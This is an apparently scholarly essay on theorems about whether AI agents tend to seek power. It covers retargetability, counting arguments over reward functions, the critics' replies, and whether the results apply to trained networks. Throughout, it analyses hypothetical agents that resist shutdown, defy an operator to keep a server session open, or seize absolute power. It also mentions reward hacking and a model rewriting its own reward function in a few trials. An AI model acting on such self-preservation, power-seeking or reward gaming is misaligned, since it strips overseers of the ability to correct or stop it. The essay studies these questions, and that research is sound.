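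The more skilled the agent, the more strongly the outcome depends on the parameter. One procedure covered by the theorem draws k options at random and takes the best, so k sets how hard the agent searches. With one draw, the agent chooses at random, and fruit is more likely than death under all six arrangements. With two draws, death is more likely, at 5/9, under the two arrangements that give it the highest utility. As k grows, the probability of death approaches 1 in those two cases and 0 in the other four. By the theorem's count, the least skilled agent has the most widespread tendency to survive, because a more skilled agent is more likely to choose death when death has the highest utility.

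The parameter also doesn't have to resemble a goal. Another of Turner and Tadepalli's agents has a setting from 1 to 6 and dies only if the setting is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number keeps the agent alive, so even an agent this simple is retargetable in five ways.

Dropping the optimality assumption removes the worry that the argument applies only to perfect agents. But the replacement condition doesn't set a capability threshold for concern, because even an agent that chooses at random meets it.

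The random chooser in Pac-Man still needs some ability, because it picks an ending at random and then gets there, rather than moving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this in a footnote to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose getting past the ghost takes ten correct moves in a row, with four directions to choose from each time. A player who moves at random would survive about once in a million games, whereas one who picks among the three endings at random and can reach any of them would survive two times in three. The theorem requires no skill in choosing an outcome, but in examples like this it assumes that the agent can bring about whatever it chooses. This assumption about capability is part of the description of the available outcomes, where it is easy to miss.

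### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply these ideas to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They reason about what different agents would do in the game. It was difficult for AI systems because it rarely gives any reward, and none solved it until shortly before the paper.

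On the first move, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Let A be going down the ladder and B the other four actions. An agent that picks an action at random chooses from B four times out of five. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward favours B for at least four times as many reward functions as it favours A. So does a simple learner that tries actions for a number of rounds and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward.

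The learner isn't guaranteed to be optimal, since it may never try the best action. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so its behaviour approaches that of the maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches one with a power-seeking tendency as it runs will have the tendency itself after some finite time. An example is value iteration, a standard method that improves its estimate of each state's value step by step until it finds an optimal policy. Ties are a difficulty for the conjecture. Where the optimal agent is indifferent between A and B, small errors decide what the imperfect one does, and in principle they could all favour A.

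A tendency to choose from B doesn't mean the agent survives, either. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down the ladder. Agents whose first action we can retarget tend to do something else and die. An agent that chooses among later outcomes usually goes down, because most of those outcomes require it to be alive. So only retargetability over final outcomes supports the worry about power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less concerning and less useful in practice.

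They therefore consider whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. Suppose the reward depends only on the screen at the last step, and any screen can have any reward. Far more final screens are possible if the player has left the room, because the player can be in more places, with more point totals and more combinations of items. An agent that maximises this reward therefore leaves the room for most reward functions. The ratio of reward functions for which it leaves to those for which it stays is at least the ratio of the number of final screens possible after leaving to the number possible after staying, rounded down. An agent that goes to a randomly chosen final screen also tends to leave. But to be sure of finding the best screen by brute force, the maximiser would have to search every sequence of 1,000 moves, and with five actions there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ of them.

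In section 4.3 of the paper they consider reinforcement learning instead, with a simpler reward that adds a fixed amount for each type of item the player holds at the end. They compare three levels of ability:

- DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room. No choice of item values changes that, because rewards outside the room can't affect an agent that never finds them. So we can't retarget it away from the room.
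- An algorithm that can also explore the next three rooms can finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key, as well as with a key alone. If it stays in the first room, they argue, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword.
- Go-Explore, the algorithm that solved the game, is probably better still at finding the available combinations of items, so they expect it to be even more retargetable.

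The middle case is weaker than it looks. The item values are all positive, so a sword and a key together always score more than the key alone. An algorithm that got the best score it could would leave the room whatever the values were, so it would have no preference for staying that the swap could reverse. The swap matters only for an algorithm that can reach the other rooms but sometimes gets less than the best score.

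The contrast with DQN is more convincing. DQN stays in the first room under every reward of this type, much as the stubborn agent always goes down, but it stays because it lacks skill. In the same environment, the same rewards can steer a more capable algorithm out of the room. Here, ability plausibly creates a tendency that wasn't there before.

### Do useful agents have to be retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli generalise from this contrast. They argue that a good training method works for many tasks, not just one such as cleaning a room, so we should be able to use it to produce agents that pursue many different outcomes. They speculate that algorithms often impress us because we can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another, and they expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable.

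This reintroduces a capability threshold. If we give an agent a reward of 1 for staying in the first state of *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0 for everything else, any reasonable training method will teach it to stay put. If we move the reward to the end of the game, only a strong method will teach it to get there. Similarly, they wrote in 2022 that training an agent on a task wasn't yet dangerous, because agents couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. They expect trained agents to tend to seek power in the real world once reinforcement learning reaches "a certain level".

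This threshold helps defenders of the classical arguments because, unlike optimality, it allows a system to make plenty of mistakes. One could also check for it, in principle, by training agents on reshuffled rewards and seeing where they end up. But the theorem proves only that retargetable procedures tend to seek power. The claim that capable training methods are retargetable towards outcomes that require power is a conjecture, and Turner and Tadepalli present much of the reasoning for it as speculation. They repeat the earlier paper's caveat about what the mathematics proves, and add that power-seeking isn't always a problem, since we might want a map-making robot to avoid being deactivated.

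The step from usefulness to retargetability is also less direct than it seems, because retargetability is always defined relative to a particular A and B. Suppose a training method can teach a robot to clean any room in a building and then return to its cupboard and switch off. The method can be retargeted from one room to another, but the result implies that most of its robots resist shutdown only if the method can also be retargeted from endings in which the robot is off to endings in which it is on. Success at cleaning many rooms doesn't show that it can.

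The natural reply is that retargetability is a property of the training method, not of the finished robot, as Turner and Tadepalli stress. A method good enough to teach every room could presumably also teach the robot to stay on, if someone rewarded it for that. But the majority of rewards in the theorem would then include many that nobody who wanted a cleaning robot would choose.

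## How the result depends on counting states and goals

Every version of the theorem counts reward functions, and the result depends on two choices in how the model is built. Whoever builds it chooses a list of states, which determines how many outcomes can have different rewards. They also choose how to weight the reward functions, and the definition of "most" gives every reshuffled version of a reward function the same weight. Changing either choice can turn a majority for staying on into a majority for shutting down, without making the agent any better or worse at getting what it wants.

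### Dreamland

Thorstad imagines replacing the building's single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The robot can move between any two of these states in one step but can't leave, and it can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. A big enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the robot could do in either room. The proposition on keeping options open then implies that at least as many reward functions favour Dreamland as favour the left room, and likewise for the right room.

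The building is small enough to calculate how big Dreamland has to be. Suppose the robot is perfectly patient and can stay at any state in Dreamland, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shares of reward functions for which each destination is best are:

| States in Dreamland | Dreamland | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original "off") | 23.5% | 29.4% | 47.1% |
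| 3 | 48.6% | 19.0% | 32.4% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 100 | 97.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Three kinds of sheep are enough to make Dreamland the most popular destination, and with a hundred the robot almost always retires there.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then the danger wouldn't last, because developers could remove it by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them all about the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for that answer, but it gives up the kind of counting that made shutdown seem optimal for few goals. If a hundred similar states deserve no more weight than one, we can't conclude much from how the model represents shutdown as a single state.

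The best reply is in Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective*, which responds to people other than Thorstad. They argued that one state in Turner's diagrams might really be a million states that look alike to us, in which case optimal policies would head for it. Turner once accepted this objection but came to think it was wrong, because a trained agent receives its situation in a particular encoding, such as a game screen or a set of camera images, and outputs its actions in a particular encoding. Those encodings and the way the task responds to the agent fix the states. The statement that Pac-Man's death by the red ghost is "5 googolplex" states rather than one is therefore a factual claim about the program, and it is false. Turner grants that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

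On this view, the table above is a correct prediction about a building that really has a Dreamland. Holding this view means accepting Thorstad's first option, but the solution is less simple than he suggests. The sheep attract the robot only if its reward function distinguishes between them. If the designer gives every state in Dreamland the same reward, the robot again has only one alternative, and the share falls back to 23.5%. Few of the goals anyone would want to train depend on which sheep comes next.

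The same reasoning applies to the states counted in favour of staying alive. The many possible endings in Pac-Man make survival commonly optimal only among goals that value those endings differently.

### An unread blog

*MDPs are not subjective* quotes another example from a critic. A student writes about everything they do in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different courses of action then never lead to the same state, because the blog entries differ. The map of the environment becomes a tree in which every branch splits into the same number of new branches, so every state has the same POWER. The model no longer shows a tendency to seek power, although the student's life has not changed.

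In an online discussion of this kind of case, Turner agreed with a critic that if the state includes a complete log of the agent's actions, and goals can depend on the log in any way, then most goals don't favour any particular kind of behaviour. But goals from the original model, such as wanting the robot to be in a certain room, ignore the log. They are a tiny and unusual part of the new set, and the original tendency still holds among them. Turner expected to see instrumental convergence in practice because people give agents highly structured goals. As a first approximation, he suggested giving more weight to simpler reward functions.

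This answer is sensible, but it gives the theorem a smaller role. Weighting goals equally gives different predictions for two descriptions of the same world, and Turner chooses between them by judging which goals are realistic. Weighting them by simplicity might restore the prediction, but he admitted this wasn't obvious, since some simple goals also depend on the log.

### A chatbot whose world is text

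The choice of states matters in practice for language models. The critic asked Turner about a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that the bot and the customer have written. If the bot can keep writing after the customer closes the browser window, every state leads to equally many future texts. If each state's reward is also drawn independently from the same distribution, every state has the same POWER.

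Turner agreed and said he saw no instrumentally convergent goals in that environment. The critic objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer and gain control of resources. Turner replied that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that optimal policies have no particular tendencies in this model. He thought the critic had switched from a model of the text to a model of the world. He was talking only about optimal policies, and said we can't infer anything from the result about the risks from learned ones.

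The critic then proposed a state that records the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, where the chatbot's words appear as if by magic. Turner held that this made no difference, because nothing that happens on the planet can stop the words from appearing, so the agent can neither gain nor lose the ability to act. A particular goal, such as collecting as much money as possible from the customer, might still call for hacking and manipulation. But instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and Turner saw no reason why most goals would favour hacking or manipulative text over other text.

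Letting the chatbot end the conversation changes the count. Suppose a model can either stop at once or continue and give one of four replies that end the chat. There are five possible endings. With independent, identically distributed rewards, each ending is best one time in five, so continuing is optimal for four reward functions in five. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, stopping has POWER 1/2 and continuing has POWER 4/5. In the theorem's terms, the model avoids a terminal state and seeks power, but it only writes another line, which is harmless.

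With a realistic vocabulary, the prediction becomes implausible. Suppose a model can stop or choose among 50,000 word fragments at each step, up to some length limit. More than 99.99% of possible texts then reach the limit, so an optimal model with random rewards for finished texts would almost always write to the limit. Real chatbots usually stop once they have answered, because their trainers reward good answers rather than random strings.

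### The same arithmetic with tools

Now suppose the model has tools that let it run commands on a company's server. The states describe the server, including its files, its passwords and whether the model's own process is still running. If the model lets an operator end its session, the server stays as it is. If it keeps the session open, it can put the server into any of four other configurations. This illustration again has five endings, and four in five reward functions again favour continuing, which now means defying the operator.

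The chatbot and the server agent formally have the same decision problem, and one language model could fill either role equally well. The danger depends on what the states represent. Applying the theorem to a deployed system therefore requires asking what the system can affect, and whether anyone can take that ability away, before asking how close to optimal it is.

Turner's rule that the agent's encoding fixes the states doesn't fully settle how to model the server agent. A language model with tools still takes in only text, so it gets information about the server from the text its commands return. Treating the whole text as the state gives a tree like the one the blog produced, except that a branch ends whenever the operator closes the session. Treating the server as the state gives a more natural map, but the model can observe only part of it. Developers usually reward something about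 the server, such as whether the code now passes its tests, so the server description fits their goals better, while the text description fits the system's inputs.

### Which goals to count

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by reshuffling its goals. In his example, a robot assigns a reward of 3 to "off", 2 to each of the two spots in the left room, 1 to each of the two in the right room, and 0 to everything else. This robot switches itself off. If we swap the 3 with another reward, it may go left or right instead. Of the 1,680 distinct ways to arrange these numbers, "off" is best, or ties for best, in about 28% for a perfectly patient robot. But the robot acts on the goal it has, and Thorstad calls its behaviour under the other arrangements "motivationally inert".

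Thorstad disputes the reply that the robot was lucky to get a goal that favours shutdown because slightly different training could easily have produced one of the others. He uses himself as an example. Faced with an old lady at a crossing, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those two numbers swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of reshuffled goals that favour a crime, but hardly increases the chance that he would have become a criminal.

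Suppose that each goal that accepts shutdown has n reshuffled versions that resist it, and that training is w times as likely to produce the accepting goal as any one of the resisting versions. The odds of getting an agent that resists are then n to w. With n = 500, the odds are 500 to 1 if w = 1, and 1 to 10 if w = 5,000. The theorems can put a lower limit on n, but they don't constrain w, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their footnote about what designers are likely to specify. Thorstad uses blackmail and murder to argue that w can grow as fast as n, because whatever steers someone away from one crime tends to steer them away from the rest.

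The strongest reply is that nobody knows w for a system that doesn't exist yet. Turner and colleagues mention using their theory this way, to reason about future agents whose details are unknown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains how such ignorance could support a worry. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, it is hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency from a particular agent. This argument also assumes that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals and that it is difficult to give an AI system the goals we want. Tarsney isn't sure about the second assumption. He adds that the worry hardly depends on precise odds, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is alarming.

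Thorstad had already objected to this use of ignorance in an earlier version of his argument. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that we want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will actually make. A theorem that leaves out designers shows at most that they should use some judgement. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about how far training moves an agent away from an even spread of goals, which is an empirical question.

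### Staying on and taking over

Thorstad argues that even if the count is right and most agents would avoid being shut down, this is the wrong premise for the argument about catastrophe, which needs agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Shutdown avoidance mostly helps at a later step, by answering the objection that we could switch off an AI system that tried to take over, but it doesn't show that a system would try.

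Thorstad considers two ways to get from the theorem to Turner and colleagues' conjecture about agents that accumulate resources at others' expense. The first is to argue that an agent needs resources to keep its options open. But it may not need enough of them to cause a catastrophe, and an agent that prefers to have options need not prefer to make them as secure as possible. The second is to argue that the theorem itself shows that agents seek power. But POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

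Thorstad says the argument would work if the agent regards disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. That isn't far-fetched if people control the off switch and want to use it. But how much the agent would do to remove a small risk of shutdown depends heavily on its patience. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 each year while it is running and 0 once it is off, and each year there is a 1% chance that people will switch it off. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the risk eventually reduces that average to 0, so it would accept any temporary loss to remove the risk. If each year's reward counts for 10% less than the previous year's, the risk lowers the agent's expected total from 10 to about 9.2, and it would give up at most about 8% of what it could otherwise get. The easy argument from shutdown avoidance to total control therefore relies on the unlimited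 patience that the shutdown corollary also assumes.

It also relies on conflict. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them could get the others to accept a different order. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. An agent that people want to switch off against its wishes is in such a contest, but one that only wants more options may not be.

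### What remains when we assume very little

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks which means agents would favour if we assume as little as possible about what they want. He uses decision theory, the general study of rational choice, so his argument doesn't depend on the details of MDPs. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that agents tend to favour only three things: keeping their options open, keeping their present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Two of these are close to items on Bostrom's list or to results in Turner and colleagues' paper, but none of the three is power over other people.

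The preference for leaving less to chance is the least familiar. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that it values each outcome at an independent random number between 0 and 1. The toss is worth the average of two of these numbers, and an average is less often very high than a single number, so the toss is less likely to be the best option. The agent chooses it about 29% of the time and each of the certain outcomes about 35% of the time. This bias is mild and gives no reason to expect the agent to take over.

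Gallow also argues, as Thorstad reports, that getting rid of people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He objects, too, to making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, then power is useful by definition, but Tarsney quotes Gallow's remark that this makes the claim "uninteresting". We want to know about power that could hurt people, and the thesis is easier to prove when power is defined in a more harmless sense.

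### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree, in which some steps are the agent's choices, others are settled by chance, and each path ends in an outcome. The agent maximises expected utility and cares only about the final outcome. It is "random" in that its utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Reshuffling an assignment of utilities among the outcomes doesn't change its probability, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and the chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. Tarsney uses the reshuffling condition to express ignorance of the agent's goals, so his count relies on the assumption about weights that Thorstad attacks.

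Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability for each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also has room to improve on each of the second's lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. He thinks that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power can have roughly this effect.

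These results are elementary, as he admits, but they apply widely. A living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many lotteries as death. An agent can always ignore free information, so gathering it never shrinks the range of lotteries it can get, and neither does becoming better at drawing conclusions from evidence. The results also show that any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach a more powerful position, if that position has room to improve in every direction.

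In most real decisions, however, each choice opens some possibilities and closes others, so neither keeps open everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such cases and still predict what random agents are likely to do. Suppose there are three outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them and get the other two with equal probability. A "boost" lets it raise the probability of one to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the veto, which has an expected value of 1, compared with 4/5 for the boost. A fussy agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the boost, which has an expected value of 3/5, compared with 1/2 for the veto.

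Most agents will choose the veto if most are easily pleased, and the boost if most are fussy. Both populations satisfy Tarsney's conditions, provided that each also contains a few agents of every other kind. With independent, uniform utilities, agents choose the veto two times in three, but that figure comes from the uniform distribution, not from anything about power. Without knowing which kinds of goals are common, we can't say which position is more powerful in a sense that would predict the agents' choices.

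### Near-absolute power

The difficulty disappears when an agent can have absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can have the outcome it values most without choosing between a veto and a boost, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Nobody will ever have that much power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive.

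Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents with many competitors, such as people today. Even the most powerful people can't hope for total control, and seeking power is risky and rules out some good things, such as a quiet private life.

How likely success must be before an agent tries to seize power depends on what it would give up by trying. For example, scale an agent's utilities so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. Let v be the value of its present prospects, and suppose that an attempt to seize absolute power leads to the best outcome with probability p and otherwise to the worst. The agent will try if p is greater than v. If v is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, 10% of agents will try when the chance of success is 10%, and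 95% will try when it is 95%. The agents are equally rational in both cases, and only their chance of success differs. These figures depend on the assumed spread of v, and Tarsney leaves realistic estimates of this kind to future research.

This makes Tarsney's condition a threshold of opportunity. The agents whose behaviour we can predict from the thesis differ from the others in the range of outcomes within their reach, not in optimality, since all of them maximise expected utility. That range depends partly on the agent's skill and partly on its surroundings: what it has access to, how many rivals it has, and how well they defend themselves. A superhuman planner confined to a text-only chat could fall below the threshold, and a less able system in charge of a country's power grid and weapons could be much closer to it.

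The threshold doesn't remove the need for assumptions about goals. Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power regardless of what it would bring them. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents might still lean towards power overall. But Thorstad would say the dislike is much more likely in an agent that we know has learned from human examples. An agent with a strong enough dislike would turn down even absolute power, however good its chances of getting it.

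## Whether the result carries over to trained networks

Developers choose one reward, adjust a network's parameters until the results are good enough or the budget runs out, and release the resulting network. This differs from picking a reward function at random and finding the best policy for it. To get from "most reward functions favour staying on" to a prediction about the released network, we need to know what goal, if any, training has given it and how it would act on that goal in situations that training didn't include. Turner at first thought that optimal policies were a good enough guide to how trained networks behave, but later changed his mind.

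### Skill and cheat sheets

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued with Turner about this in 2020 on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a web page of brief posts and replies. Ngo thought that whether most goals lead to power-seeking depends on how the agent came by its goal. If an agent could already make long-term plans, and someone then trained it on a random reward, he agreed it would probably come to want things like survival and resources. But if someone trained a network with random starting parameters on a random reward, he expected it to get stuck in a mediocre routine and never form the idea of a goal. People choose the rewards while a system is becoming more capable, so he thought they might produce intelligent agents that lack whatever it takes to be ambitious on a large scale.

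Turner answered that he had mostly been discussing optimal policies, and agreed that the path of training matters too. Ngo replied that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive success, is the best possible arrangement of neurons. Someone with that arrangement would probably be born knowing a vast amount, so that policy doesn't help us predict what actual people do.

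Turner defended the idealisation as a first step. He compared Ngo to someone who hears an explanation of how a spherical cow rolls downhill and objects that cows aren't spheres. He said people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on the optimal policy, so we should at least know how optimal agents behave. It is also easier to prove things about optimal behaviour than about nearly optimal behaviour.

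But the proofs of convergence cover algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every state, and Turner admitted that nobody uses those for serious problems. Ngo's deeper objection was that an optimal table is "a cheat sheet", which looks like skill only in very simple cases. He compared it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic list. The perfect noughts-and-crosses program is a real cheat sheet, and studying it wouldn't tell us much about how a good chess player thinks.

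Turner's better argument didn't depend on optimality. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if even we can see that an agent can better achieve most goals by staying on, a superintelligent agent can see it too. The argument requires only that the agent has a goal, compares ways of achieving it, and is at least as good at the comparison as we are.

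Ngo's last objection was to the assumption about goals. Instrumental convergence concerns how a trained agent pursues the goals it has learned, which may be very unlike a randomly chosen reward function. He suggested that training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes. Rule-following agents could do well on almost every reward without seeking power. Turner accepted that this was an important consideration.

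In the AXRP interview of September 2021, Turner already called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for making advanced AI safe. An agent that maximises an objective considers every outcome it could bring about and picks the one its rule ranks highest. Later, in an undated note added to his old reply, he wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less impactful.

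He still thought the theorems were interesting as claims about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". On this reading, a network divides the world into possible outcomes in its own way, ranks them, and searches for a plan that leads to a highly ranked one. The swaps in the proof then apply to the network's ranking of its own outcomes. The theorem would therefore cover a mediocre planner but not a network that scores perfectly by habit, so we couldn't tell from a system's score whether it was above the threshold.

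### What reward does to a network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a network needn't adopt its training reward as a goal. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that outputs with high scores become more likely. In the simplest one, REINFORCE, each output leads to this update:

change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes the output more likely

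Suppose a network has one parameter, x, and answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It starts at x = 0, where the probability is 50%, and is trained with a step size of 1. If it answers correctly and receives a reward of 1, x rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. With a reward of 2, x would rise to 1 and the probability to 73%. The reward affects how far x moves, but it isn't part of the network's input, and deleting the reward function after training wouldn't change how the network answers.

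High reward therefore strengthens whatever computation produced the output, which might be a wish for reward, a wish to help the user, or a habit. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. His example is an agent that would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. He thought that capable networks would probably not turn out like this, and that the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that they must.

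Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals. They add that rewarding a network doesn't ensure that it will optimise reward outside its training situations.

This matters most for the theorem about optimal policies, which predicts nothing about a network that isn't pursuing its reward. The theorem about retargetability is less vulnerable because it applies to the training process, not the finished network. It only needs changes in the reward to reliably change the behaviour, which can happen even if the network isn't pursuing its reward. But the formula above shows that rewards affect the network only through what it does in training. If designers swap the rewards of two states that the network never visits, every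 update stays the same and so does the finished network. We therefore can't retarget a network's behaviour in unfamiliar situations by changing rewards that it never receives, and those situations are where people most fear power-seeking.

In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and the related but more elaborate PPO. Model-free systems don't plan with a learned model of their environment. The essay's argument doesn't apply to a chess program that searches for the move with the highest predicted score, because the program uses the score to choose. Some critics say that language models also fall outside this scope, and that models which cheat on their tests are plainly optimising reward. However, developers commonly train language models with PPO and similar methods, so the argument does cover that part of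 their training.

Cheating is harder to interpret. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem scores in an unintended way. Turner calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Anthropic researchers tried to lead their model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and by Turner's count it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

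Turner has nevertheless withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a desire for reward would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, before a system had learned what reward is. But language models already learn about reward while being trained to predict text. He now considers it more likely that reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing tendency to think about reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task.

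### Would a network come to want reward?

Ngo also expects reward to be a hard goal to learn, because it is abstract and only loosely connected to what a network observes. He made this objection to Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that the easiest way to train very capable AI would probably lead to an AI takeover. Cotra replied that she thought a system was about 50% likely to come to care about some version of reward. She had also allowed for systems that care about something else and get high reward in pursuing it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought that reward might be no harder to learn than anything else, because an AI system observes only its training data and reward plays a central part in that data.

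Turner and Christiano also disagreed about how strongly the human case bears on what reinforcement learners come to care about. Turner pointed out that people learn partly by reinforcement and still care about their children and friends, not just about signals in their brains. Christiano thought this was very weak evidence, since evolution selected animals for pursuing things in the world and could have made them do so by means other than reinforcement. If there were an 80% chance that humans would care about the world even when reinforcement learners usually care only about reward, observing that humans do care could change the odds by at most a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

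If a network does end up with reward as its one definite goal, we hardly need to count reward functions, because we can ask directly whether taking control of the people who set the reward would serve that goal. We need to count only if we don't know what the network has learned. Cotra's critics and defenders agree that we can't learn this from its behaviour in training, because a network whose goal is reward and one whose goal is to do the task well can behave identically there.

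### Goals that training can't tell apart

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind apply the counting argument to this remaining uncertainty. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

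They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that pursues the coin behaves the same as one that heads for the end. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others let it carry on. Rewards in states that the agent never visited during training didn't affect the reward it received. Krakovna and Kramar therefore argue that swapping them produces a reward function that is still compatible with training.

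They swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a recurrent state, which is one the agent can keep returning to. In their model the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, and then nothing more happens. This differs from Turner's robot in the building, which collected the reward for "off" forever. Let V be the number of times the agent can expect to visit the recurrent state, counting later visits for less. If shutdown is the best choice, then

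reward for shutdown ≥ V × reward for the recurrent state

If V is greater than 1, the shutdown reward must be the larger of the two. After the swap, staying on is better because the agent can collect the larger reward V times in the recurrent state, whereas shutdown gives the smaller reward once.

Whether the condition on V holds depends on the discount rate γ. An agent that can reach the recurrent state in one step and stay there has V = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If the state is ten steps away, V is greater than 1 only when γ is above about 0.82. At a hundred steps, γ must be above about 0.97. A very impatient agent may therefore have no reason to stay on for distant rewards.

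If n recurrent states meet the condition, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on multiple swaps applies, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, ignoring ties. For example, suppose the unvisited states are shutdown and nine places that the agent can reach in one step and stay in, and each has a reward of 0 or 1. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign these rewards are compatible with the same training. Shutdown is the only best choice if its reward is 1 and the nine places have 0. If all ten have 0, the agent is indifferent. Under the other 1,022 assignments, staying on is a best choice.

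This fixes a weakness in the original theorem, which counted many goals that training would have ruled out. But the agent still has to act well on its learned goal in a situation it has never encountered. Krakovna and Kramar assume its policy is optimal for that goal, and they don't list this assumption among the simplifications they would like others to relax.

The proof doesn't require the agent to be close to optimal. Suppose the agent would collect only a fifth of the reward available from staying on, and knows this. If V = 10, staying on is still worth two visits, so the swap works as before. The result still applies as long as the agent has a goal, compares shutting down with carrying on, and can manage more than one visit after discounting for delay.

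### Whether a language model meets the assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training draws that goal at random from those compatible with training, states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the discount rate is high, and the agent can't return to any training state from the new situation. A language model easily meets the finiteness assumption because it has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length.

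It's much less clear that a language model learns a goal. Turner thinks of a network as a collection of "shards", which are learned tendencies that become active in particular situations. He reports evidence of several of them in a network trained to solve mazes. Ngo complains that this comes close to the usual assumption that networks are just sets of heuristics. He finds it more useful to ask how simple tendencies combine into larger, more goal-directed parts. On either view, having a goal is a matter of degree. A chat model also takes much of its immediate purpose from the user's request, so the goal it pursues in one conversation may be absent from the next.

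Dropping the rule against negative rewards can reverse the result. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent can either shut down, receiving one reward, or move to a place where it can stay and collect the same reward at every step, which is worth ten times that reward. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is better only 5% of the time. If both are between −1 and 0, as when every step of work carries a penalty, shutdown is better 95% of the time, because it ends the penalties. In Turner's original model, subtracting 1 from every reward makes no difference, because the agent keeps collecting a reward while it is off. Nobody knows whether continued activity counts as a gain or a loss under a language model's learned goal, if it has one.

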